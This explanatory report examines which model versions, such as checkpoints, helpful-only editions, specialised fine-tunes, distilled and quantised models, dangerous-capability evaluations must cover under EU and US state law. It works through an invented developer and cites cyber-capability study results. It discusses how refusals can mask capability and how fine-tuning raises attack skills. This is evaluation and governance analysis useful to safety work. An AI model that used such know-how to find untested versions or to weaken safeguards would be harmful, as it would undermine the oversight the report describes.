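# Which Model Versions, Modifications and Deployment Routes Dangerous-Capability Evaluations Must Cover

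## Why one AI model becomes many versions to test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, run these tests before release and sometimes during training. Government institutes and independent firms run others. The test may be a set of exam questions, a hacking exercise, or a trial that compares people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine. Developers publish results in a document called a system card or model report.

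A single release usually includes more than one model. The company may sell the model as an assistant, give security researchers a less restricted edition, teach a smaller and cheaper model to imitate it, let customers train it further, and keep an unrestricted copy for its own staff. Each of these is a model version, meaning a particular form of a model defined by its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), safeguards, tools and settings. Someone has to decide which versions the published results describe and which need their own tests.

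### What the tests decide

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. Testers work out how a model might cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to perform the proxies. If it can, the developer acts, for instance by holding back the release or pausing training until it has dealt with the risk.

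Many large developers write down in advance which capabilities would require action. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), in which the industry body Frontier Model Forum describes its members' practices, evaluation results then inform decisions about safeguards and further development. A worrying result during training can also lead a developer to tighten security around the weights, because someone who stole them could use the model even if it were never released.

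In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Based on these judgments, it released Fable 5.1, the general-access product, with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable.

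A model that succeeds at a proxy task has the capability the task measures. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure supports a claim of safety only if the testers thought of all the relevant routes to harm, if the dangerous task cannot be done without the ability to do the proxy task, and if the testers elicited the model's best performance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally not enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

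### A score belongs to a version and its conditions

Elicitation is the work of getting the most out of a model. Testers rewrite prompts, allow more reasoning, count the best of several attempts, connect the model to web search or a programming environment, or fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of data). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, stresses that identical models can perform very differently on the same task depending on how well testers do this. The UK's AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Prompts and tools tuned on one version may therefore understate what the next version can do.

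The amount of elicitation needed depends on who will use the model. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring elicitation to match both the capabilities of likely misusers and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. Two products with the same weights but different customers can therefore need different tests.

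For these reasons, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state exactly which versions they tested, whether any was identical to the released version, and which safeguards were active during testing. A developer that tested only an earlier or alternative version should also estimate how much that version's capability differs from the released version's. No established method exists for making this estimate, so a brief qualitative description is enough under the standard.

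### Capability and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do. Safeguards limit harmful use, and they affect what users can get the model to do. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering prompts and answers, and limiting who has access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, separates model-level safeguards, such as safety training, from product-level ones, such as a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and controls on network access. When a model is moved to another product, its refusal training carries over because it is part of the weights, but whoever runs the new product has to set up a sandbox again.

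Safeguards also differ by stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against large-scale misuse once outside users have access.

A test that mixes capability with safeguards can mislead in either direction. In July 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign. A version without refusal training fell well below the capability an autonomous operation would need, and the fully trained model refused to take part. The refusals alone could not have shown whether the model lacked the ability. When Anthropic ran an influence-campaign evaluation on Mythos 5.1 some weeks later, the version without refusals scored within the range the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called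 the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared too easy to separate strong models. Still, a safety argument for Mythos 5.1 has to rely more on refusals than one for Opus 5 does.

Developers do not always distinguish the terms. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. But it also reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. "No safeguards" probably means that the extra filters for biology and cybersecurity are off. A reader who took the phrase literally would misjudge what the tests of Mythos 5.1 measured.

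Safeguards can change which model answers a prompt. When a filter flags a prompt to the earlier Claude Fable 5, the system can send it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, as DeepLearning.AI explained in *Behold Mythos!* (2026). Someone testing Fable 5 on biology questions with this fallback on would be scoring Opus 4.8 for part of the test.

### The kinds of variant

Training produces the first variants. A *training checkpoint*, or snapshot, is a copy of the weights that the developer saves partway through training. To make a *post-trained version*, the developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. The public normally uses this version.

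A *helpful-only version*, sometimes called a low-refusal model, follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. Testers use it to see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, since a determined attacker might get past refusals too. It does not always score highest. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model whose safeguarded version did better than the unsafeguarded one on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removes refusals also reduces performance somewhat.

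A *specialised fine-tune* is a version that someone has trained further for one kind of work. A recent example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which the company announced on 5 November 2026 and trained to find and validate exploitable software flaws. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as an Astra model, a reference to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to a CyberScoop report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. On those tasks, testing Astra with fewer refusals would therefore not have been an adequate substitute for testing GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" in cybersecurity under its safety framework and gives it only to vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity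 Rating*.

An *adapter* is a small set of extra trained parameters that alters a model's behavior without changing its original weights. A company can keep one large model and load a different adapter for each customer. A *merged model* combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and may involve no further training.

Two more variants save money. A *distilled model* is a model, usually a smaller one, that a developer trains on another model's outputs. Its weights are new, and what it inherits depends on which outputs it was trained on. A *quantised model* has the original weights stored at lower numerical precision, so that it runs on less hardware. A company can quantise a model without announcing it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that cloud providers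 may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities because they quantise it or limit how much text it can take in.

A derived model is one that someone makes from another model by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or compression. A version can also have *the same weights with other tools or safeguards*. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are examples. Another is a chat model that its developer connects to a code environment, where it can carry out steps that it could previously only describe.

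### An invented example

Larkmoor and its models are invented examples that the later sections work through step by step. Larkmoor trains a general model, Lark, with 3×10^26 FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, and some laws use the total number performed in training to decide which models they cover. Larkmoor also trains a separate model, Wren, with a tenth of the computation, 3×10^25 FLOP. Wren is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, run them and change them.

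| Version | What it is | How it reaches users |
|---|---|---|
| Lark assistant | Post-trained version of Lark with full safeguards | Larkmoor's own app and two cloud resellers |
| Lark for security | Same weights as the assistant, fewer safeguards | Direct access for vetted security firms |
| Lark Mini | Small model distilled from Lark | Offered to customers as a product of its own |
| Customer fine-tunes | Versions that customers train on their own data | Larkmoor's fine-tuning service |
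| Lark helpful-only | Version of Lark without refusal training | Internal use at a Larkmoor subsidiary |
| Wren | Separate open-weight model | Public download |
| Modified Wren | Wren after an outside firm has changed it | Whatever route that firm chooses |

The right-hand column lists deployment routes, the ways a model reaches its users. There are more versions than the seven rows listed, because the fourth row covers one model for each of Larkmoor's fine-tuning customers, and other firms may change Wren without telling anyone.

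### Two ways to get coverage wrong

Larkmoor could wrongly apply one version's test result to another. Suppose its testers ask the Lark assistant to write attack code, record that it refuses, and rate the whole Lark family "low cyber risk". The refusals may depend on safeguards that the security firms' version lacks, and a customer's further training may weaken them. Lark Mini has different weights, so the result may not apply to it either.

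Even a single version can change while it is being tested. Under the EU Code, outside evaluators should get at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that a developer may change the model significantly during those weeks, leaving the tested version too different from the released one. Some developers test a late checkpoint and then use automated measures to check whether later changes stay within bounds. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described those techniques as not yet reliable and recommended testing a model identical or very similar to the released one.

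The opposite error is to repeat tests that add no new information. If both clouds serve the Lark assistant with the same weights and settings as the app, three full rounds of biology tests would measure one capability three times. Larkmoor still needs to check whether the clouds do serve it that way. NAAIMES suggests that evaluators run a small trial set, compare the results with published scores, and look further only if they find a substantial gap.

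Some tests take far more time and resources than others. The Frontier Model Forum reports that comparing a new model with an older one on automated benchmarks takes days. Testing for a specific skill that is now a bottleneck for attackers can take up to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings raise questions. Simulating a large part of an attack, with novices working through the steps with and without the model, takes many more resources, and the Forum doubts it is feasible, or even informative, for every model. Developers typically skip the full assessment for models they expect to remain well below the frontier. Charnock and colleagues likewise think basic access for outside evaluators might suffice for a minor update.

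A missed capability can end in severe harm, whereas an unneeded test wastes effort, so the Forum says developers may lean towards testing too many models. But evaluators' time is limited. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Larkmoor's evaluators had the same week and spent it confirming the app's scores on two clouds, they would have no time left to test the security firms' version or Lark Mini.

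## What the law counts as one model and one developer

Larkmoor's evaluators have time to test only some of its model versions. Before choosing, the company needs to know which ones the law requires it to assess. Laws impose that duty on the "provider" or "developer" of a "model", but they define these words differently. For example, Lark Mini probably counts as part of Lark in the EU, but California's law may not cover it at all.

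### What the EU counts as one model

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models, including model evaluations, on providers of models "with systemic risk". A provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. Lark (3×10^26) and Wren (3×10^25) both exceed that threshold.

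To apply the rule, Larkmoor has to know where one model ends and another begins. Under section 2.2 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the foundational training on a large amount of data that builds its general capabilities. Everything the provider or someone working on its behalf later develops from that run, before or after release, belongs to the same model. The Commission reads "model" this broadly because distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to draw a line between one model and the next.

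Under the lifecycle rule, the Lark assistant, Lark for security and Lark helpful-only are one model because Larkmoor made all three from a single pre-training run. Wren is a second model because it had its own run. A specialised fine-tune by the same company counts as part of the model it came from. Without this rule, a developer might try to present a cybersecurity fine-tune as a narrow model, since the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as one trained specifically to transcribe speech.

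It is less certain whether Lark Mini counts as part of Lark. The Commission names distillation among the techniques that blur the line, which suggests that a provider's own distilled models belong with the original. But a developer can also give a small model its own large pre-training run and use the bigger model's outputs only near the end. Read literally, the rule would then start a new lifecycle with that run. If Mini is part of Lark, it falls under the systemic-risk duties whatever its size, but as a separate model it might stay below 10^25 FLOP and avoid them. Larkmoor would be safer treating Mini as part of Lark and recording how it trained the model, in case the Commission asks.

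What the law counts as one model can still need several tests. Under the rule, Larkmoor has a single continuing duty to assess and reduce the risk from Lark, and to keep its documentation up to date as it releases and withdraws versions. The Act defines placing on the market as the *first* time a provider makes a model available in the EU. If Mini is part of Lark, launching it six months after the assistant is not a new placing on the market, so Larkmoor does not automatically have to repeat the full assessment required before a first release. Whether it must run new tests then depends on how much the launch changes the risk.

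When a provider notifies the Commission of a model above the threshold, it can contest the model's legal class by arguing that its capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to change the class, because the provider still has to assess and manage the risk they address. Larkmoor could make the capability argument for Wren, but it would carry the burden of proof and need evidence such as benchmark results. Its duties would continue while the Commission decided. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so Larkmoor's argument would be stronger the further other models had moved ahead of Wren by then.

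The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that defines its models more narrowly than the guidelines do should expect to defend that choice.

### Who counts as the provider

When a developer uploads a model to a repository that another firm runs, the European Commission treats the developer as the provider, not the firm that runs the repository. The same reasoning should apply to Larkmoor's two cloud resellers as long as they leave Lark unchanged.

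Selling only outside the EU might not exempt Larkmoor from the law either. If a customer in another country builds Lark into a product and sells that product in the EU, Larkmoor is still the provider of the model unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU. If it has, the customer becomes the provider.

A different rule applies to a downstream modifier, an outside firm that changes the model without acting for Larkmoor. The firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

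Neither rule clearly covers Larkmoor's customer fine-tunes. The customers choose the data, but the training runs on Larkmoor's service and Larkmoor keeps the weights. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through an API as its example. On that basis, the customers' versions may count as part of Larkmoor's own model. The Commission judges each case separately, so Larkmoor should not assume that its customers have taken over the duty.

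### Which versions the EU Code covers

The lifecycle rule determines what belongs to Lark. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice determines which of those versions a risk assessment has to take in. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, acknowledge in the chapter's glossary that one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the systemic risk. These include:

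- the most advanced versions;
- those same versions with few or no safeguards against systemic risk;
- the versions that people use widely.

The list is a minimum, because the glossary defines "including" as introducing the least that a term requires and indicating that there may be other items. A developer therefore cannot consider only the listed items if another version adds to the risk.

Larkmoor's assistant is both its most advanced version and its most widely used. Lark for security and Lark helpful-only are also covered because they have the same capabilities with fewer safeguards. Lark Mini is covered if it is popular, even though it is weaker. A single customer's fine-tune might add almost no risk, but a few hundred fine-tunes with weakened refusals could together create a risk that Larkmoor has to assess.

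Samwald and colleagues do not explain whether "most advanced" means the best model overall or the best at a particular dangerous task. The difference matters for a specialised version such as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates above its general model on most cyber tasks. A developer that considered only overall ability could leave out the version with the strongest attack skills. The second reading fits the definition better, because the definition starts from the versions that make up the risk.

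"Model" has the narrower meaning of a single version when a signatory compares models, for example to argue that a new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. Larkmoor could not compare the Lark assistant on biology with Lark Mini on cybersecurity and present the result as one comparison.

The chapter applies to models, not to the products built on them, but signatories agree to consider those products as far as they can reasonably foresee them, including the surrounding software and the computing power available when the model runs. If Larkmoor connects the assistant to a code environment, it has not made a new model, but its assessment must now consider that environment. The glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, so Lark helpful-only stays in the assessment even if Larkmoor keeps it from the public.

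None of this requires a full set of tests for every version. Samwald and colleagues state that signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate to the model's risks. Larkmoor can rely on one result for several versions if it can explain why the result still holds for each.

### Who has signed, and which text applies

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately, as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter only. Meta was not on the list, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, had reported that it declined to sign.

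The page does not list the 21 signatories by chapter. The large developers probably accepted the safety chapter, because the Commission notes a restriction only for xAI. It is less clear whether smaller firms did, because signing that chapter is optional for a provider that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Anyone who wants to hold a smaller signatory to the glossary's definition would need to check which chapters it signed.

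A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The Commission expects it to explain how its own measures meet the legal duties, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. The company may also receive more requests for information, including about changes to its models throughout their lifecycle.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law that had entered into force a few days earlier, postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the Commission body in charge of enforcement, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

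The July 2025 text of the Code still appears to be in use. The European Commission's page mentioned no revision in September 2026, and in late October the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interpreted Commitment 8 under its original number. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any updated text, so after an update readers will need to know which edition a company signed.

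The Commission consulted on a draft of the guidelines in spring 2025 and changed its position on several points before publishing the final version (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025), so figures from the draft are unreliable. A legal update from Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but this is more likely an error than a new edition, because the document itself is dated 18 July 2025.

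### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is a general model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

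Lark's training compute is three times this threshold, while Wren, which the EU presumes to carry systemic risk, is well below it. Larkmoor would have to use more than another 7×10^25 FLOP to train Wren further before the law covered it, over twice the compute of the original training. Because later training counts toward the total, a developer can't avoid the law by keeping a model just below 10^26 FLOP and calling the rest of the training fine-tuning.

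The law places duties on the "frontier developer", a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computation on it to meet the law's threshold. A customer that fine-tunes Lark with a tiny fraction of the original computation does not become a frontier developer, even though the resulting model is derived from a frontier model.

SB 53 does not mention distillation, so Lark Mini's status depends on how Larkmoor made it. If Larkmoor trained a new small model on Lark's outputs with less than 10^26 FLOP, the natural reading is that Mini is not a frontier model. If it cut down Lark's own weights and trained the result further, Mini is arguably a modification of Lark, so the compute from Lark's original training run counts towards Mini's total. Two small models could therefore have the same abilities even though only one counts as a frontier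 model.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must give basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model.

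The statute does not define "substantially modified". It requires a large frontier developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The company writes its own test and must then comply with it. It can fit the test to the way it develops models, but it can also choose a loose one. A reviewer should find the test in the framework, check that the company applied it, and separately judge whether the test was sensible.

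Larkmoor changed the safeguards in Lark for security but not the weights. If Larkmoor's framework counted only further training as a substantial modification, the security edition would never qualify, although outside firms could now get more dangerous help from it. Larkmoor could avoid the problem by describing both editions in one system card, since SB 53 lets a developer publish the required information as part of a larger document.

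### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a minimum computing cost of $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53 and replaced the cost test for developers with a $500 million revenue test.

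Many descriptions of New York's law predate its amendments, so Larkmoor should apply the $5 million figure to Lark Mini only if the amended definition contains it. Larkmoor also should not assume that New York treats distillation as California does just because the two laws now follow the same template.

A company that has already worked out how California's law applies to it should also read Illinois' SB 315 separately, to check how it counts computation, whether it names distilled models, which changes to a model require a new report, and whose revenue it counts.

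### Subsidiaries and affiliates

SB 53 treats a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. The statute does not define "control", but its definition of "affiliate" closely follows one in US securities rules, where control means the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, a contract or other means. A court might borrow that meaning, in which case a minority investor with strong contractual rights could count as an affiliate.

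Suppose Larkmoor earned $350 million last year and its subsidiary earned $200 million. The law adds their revenue together, and the total is over the $500 million threshold, so Larkmoor has to publish a framework and summarise its risk assessments. If the law counted each company separately, a wealthy group could avoid these duties by training its models in a company with almost no revenue and selling them through another.

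Under SB 53, affiliates' revenue counts towards a developer's size, but a large frontier developer's framework covers only its own frontier models. If a subsidiary of such a developer trained a 2×10^26 FLOP model itself, the subsidiary would be a frontier developer, and the group's revenue would make it a large one. It would then need its own framework and reports. If it trained a model with only 10^25 FLOP, SB 53 would require nothing for that model from either company.

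SB 53 has no matching rule that adds up affiliates' computation. If one company in a group trains a model with 6×10^25 FLOP and a sister company adds another 6×10^25, the finished model is over 10^26, but neither company has used that much itself. On the wording alone, each could claim not to be a frontier developer, though a regulator might answer that one was acting for the other. Someone checking such a group's coverage should ask for the total computation spent on each model, not just one company's figure.

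SB 53 also does not settle whether the subsidiary that uses Lark helpful-only is a "third party". If it is, Larkmoor has deployed the model and may have to publish a transparency report. If it is not, Larkmoor's framework must address the subsidiary's use as internal use.

In the EU, a model's provider is whoever developed it, or had it developed, and put it on the market under their own name. Ownership does not decide the matter. The European Commission gives the example of a company that has another company develop a model for it and then markets the model, which makes the first company the provider. Likewise, a parent company is the provider if it has its subsidiary train a model and sells it under the parent's name, but a subsidiary that both trains and sells a model is the provider itself.

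Similarly, under the lifecycle rule, if the subsidiary fine-tunes Lark on Larkmoor's behalf, the result is part of Lark. If it does so for its own purposes, it may be a downstream modifier even though Larkmoor owns it. Ownership does matter for outside testing under the Code. Samwald and colleagues exclude from "independent external" evaluators anyone who depends financially or operationally on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. A testing firm that depended on contracts from Larkmoor's subsidiary for its income would not qualify.

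### What an acquisition changes

In 2026 SpaceX, which had already taken over the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor, a company best known for its AI coding tool. Assuming SpaceX controls both, xAI and Cursor are now affiliates under SB 53. If Cursor trained a frontier model, the whole group's revenue would count in deciding whether Cursor was a large frontier developer. The statute does not specify whether that includes revenue an affiliate earned in the previous year but before it joined the group.

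The purchase adds no computation to any model, so a Cursor model that was below 10^26 FLOP before the sale was still below it immediately afterward. Further training by the group could put the model above that threshold, because SB 53 counts later training.

In the EU, the purchase could matter if Cursor fine-tuned one of xAI's models. Before the sale, Cursor would have been an outside modifier unless xAI had hired it for the work. Now that they share an owner, it is easier to argue that Cursor acts on xAI's behalf, in which case its version would be part of xAI's model. The Commission would still have to check who ordered the work and who controls the weights.

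The sale also does not clearly extend xAI's signature of the Code to Cursor. The European Commission's list of signatories names xAI but not SpaceX or Cursor, and someone with authority to bind the provider must sign the form. Cursor could follow the Code's safety chapter without having signed it, but outsiders should not assume that it does.

A change of owner does not alter a model's weights, so earlier test results are just as informative about them. It may change who has to keep the assessment current and who can use the model. If the buyer gives thousands of its engineers access to a version that the seller had kept within a small research team, the buyer needs to check whether the seller's assessment covered that use.

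The EU rules and California's compare as follows.

| | EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | All versions that the provider develops from one large pre-training run are one model | Assessment takes in all versions that together make up the systemic risk | Each foundation model above 10^26 FLOP; no separate definition of a version |
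| Modification | The provider's own changes stay within the same model; an outside modifier becomes a provider only after a significant change | Versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards can all count | Later training adds to the FLOP total; a "substantially modified" version needs a report, but the law does not define the phrase |
| Affiliate | No ownership test; depends on who develops the model and markets it under its own name | Evaluators who depend on a signatory's subsidiaries or associates are not independent | Affiliates' revenue counts towards $500 million; their computation and models do not |
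| Internal use | Can count as placing on the market if essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU | "Use" includes the signatory's own use | A large developer's framework must cover internal use; unclear whether a subsidiary's use is internal |

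## How training, tools and computing budget change measured capabilities

The EU may treat several of Larkmoor's versions as one model, but they can score very differently on the same test. In the studies below, the largest differences came from the software around a model and the computation it could use, while quantisation usually made the least difference.

To measure the effect of one change, testers have to hold everything else fixed and run enough attempts to rule out luck. Few published comparisons of dangerous capabilities meet both conditions. The closest are mostly in cybersecurity, where a computer can check whether an attack worked. A non-exhaustive search found no controlled comparisons of fine-tuning, distillation or quantisation on biological-weapons tests. The effects could be larger or smaller there than in cybersecurity.

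### Later checkpoints

In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

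In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the first checkpoint finished the simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10 runs. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, which the first checkpoint had never finished.

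The difference on The Last Ones could be due to chance, because there were only 20 runs. The two checkpoints had nine successes in total. If those nine had been split at random between the checkpoints' runs, one of them would have received three or fewer about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). AISI would have needed 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

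This does not show that the checkpoints are equally capable. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. A cautious assessor would use 60% for the newer checkpoint, since the data give no reason to assume that its rate is still 30%. The difference would matter because attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes three has a 66% chance of at least one success at a rate of 30%, and a 94% chance at 60%.

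Confusion between the two checkpoints also affected public debate. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, some evaluators ran benchmarks on the early version, which was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but Anthropic gave outside organisations the much stronger April version. People who concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 may have been right about the version whose results they had seen.

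A later version can also get worse at particular tasks while its total score rises. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. AISI compared successive models, not checkpoints of one model, but an overall score could hide the same kind of change between checkpoints.

### Fine-tuning on specialist data

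In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how a small amount of specialist training affects performance on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player exploits a security weakness to find a hidden piece of text. They had two strong open-weight models attempt 658 exercises, then fine-tuned three sizes of a weaker model, Qwen3, on 486 of the successful runs. They tested each size on 323 other exercises before and after the fine-tuning, with three attempts at each exercise.

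The 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions each gained 5.6 percentage points, reaching 18.9% and 25.7%. The 32-billion version rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, and its score grew almost in proportion to the number of training examples. A related method, *Cyber-Zero* (2025), trains models on simulated runs that a model writes from published solutions, without carrying out any attack. The same 32-billion Qwen3 model reached 33.4% after training on 9,464 simulated runs, only slightly more than with 486 real runs.

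After training, the 32-billion-parameter model had a slightly higher average score than DeepSeek-V3-0324, the better of the two models that had supplied its training examples (31.9% against 30.3%). This is possible because Zhuo and colleagues gave those two models hints from published solutions and kept only the successful attempts, so the training data was better than the models' usual output. But on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level exercises, the fine-tuned model scored 17.5% and DeepSeek 27.5%. An evaluator who looked only at the average could therefore conclude that the fine-tuned model had caught up with DeepSeek when it was still well behind on the hardest tasks.

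Larkmoor's customers could easily fine-tune Lark on a few hundred examples, so their versions could differ noticeably from the original. The size of the difference is uncertain because Qwen3's low starting score left it plenty of room to improve. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks suggests that specialist training still helps the most capable models.

### Distillation

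A distilled model (the student) is usually more capable than it was before distillation. To decide whether the original model's (the teacher's) results apply to the student, Larkmoor also needs to know how close the student's capabilities come to the teacher's.

*CyberForge* (2026) allows both comparisons. Researchers trained three sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They then tested the models on two sets of security tasks, SEC-bench, which uses C and C++ programs like those in the training data, and PatchEval, which uses other programming languages.

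| Student | SEC-bench before → after (teacher 74.0%) | Share of gap to teacher closed | PatchEval before → after (teacher 13.0%) | Share of gap to teacher closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B (smallest) | 6.0% → 9.3% | 5% | 2.6% → 9.1% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7% → 16.7% | 12% | 3.9% → 12.8% | 98% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% → 72.7% | 92% | 12.2% → 14.8% | Student above teacher |

On SEC-bench, only the largest student scored close to the teacher. On PatchEval, the middle-sized student did too, although every model scored low on that test and small differences may be noise. Larkmoor therefore could not estimate Lark Mini's abilities by taking a fixed percentage off Lark's scores, because the right percentage would depend on Mini's size and on the task.

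Training the 31B model on its own runs raised its SEC-bench score to 64.7%, a gain nearly half as large as the one it made with GPT-5.4-mini as teacher. Training on the right kind of task apparently helps even without a stronger model to imitate.

The gain from training on another model's outputs also depends on whether they include its reasoning. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 0.76% of school mathematics problems before training and 3.43% after training on questions and final answers alone. It solved between 52% and 55% when the training data included the reasoning of commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The starting score is so low that the untrained model may have failed to give answers in the expected format, so the true gain in ability could be smaller. On a harder mathematics test, reasoning added at most about five points over answers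 alone. Mathematics is not a dangerous capability, but the result is a reason for Larkmoor to record whether it trained Mini on Lark's reasoning or only on its answers.

### Quantisation

Developers usually store weights as 16-bit numbers and quantise them to 8 or 4 bits. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested how quantisation affects performance on cyber tasks. In each of ten tasks, they gave Qwen models a description of a real software flaw and asked for an input that would crash the flawed program but not the repaired one. Each configuration attempted each task three times.

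| Model | Solved at 16 bits (of 30) | Solved after quantisation (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, 8-bit | 18 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, 4-bit | 18 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, 8-bit | 14 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, 4-bit | 14 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 8-bit | 21 | 21 |

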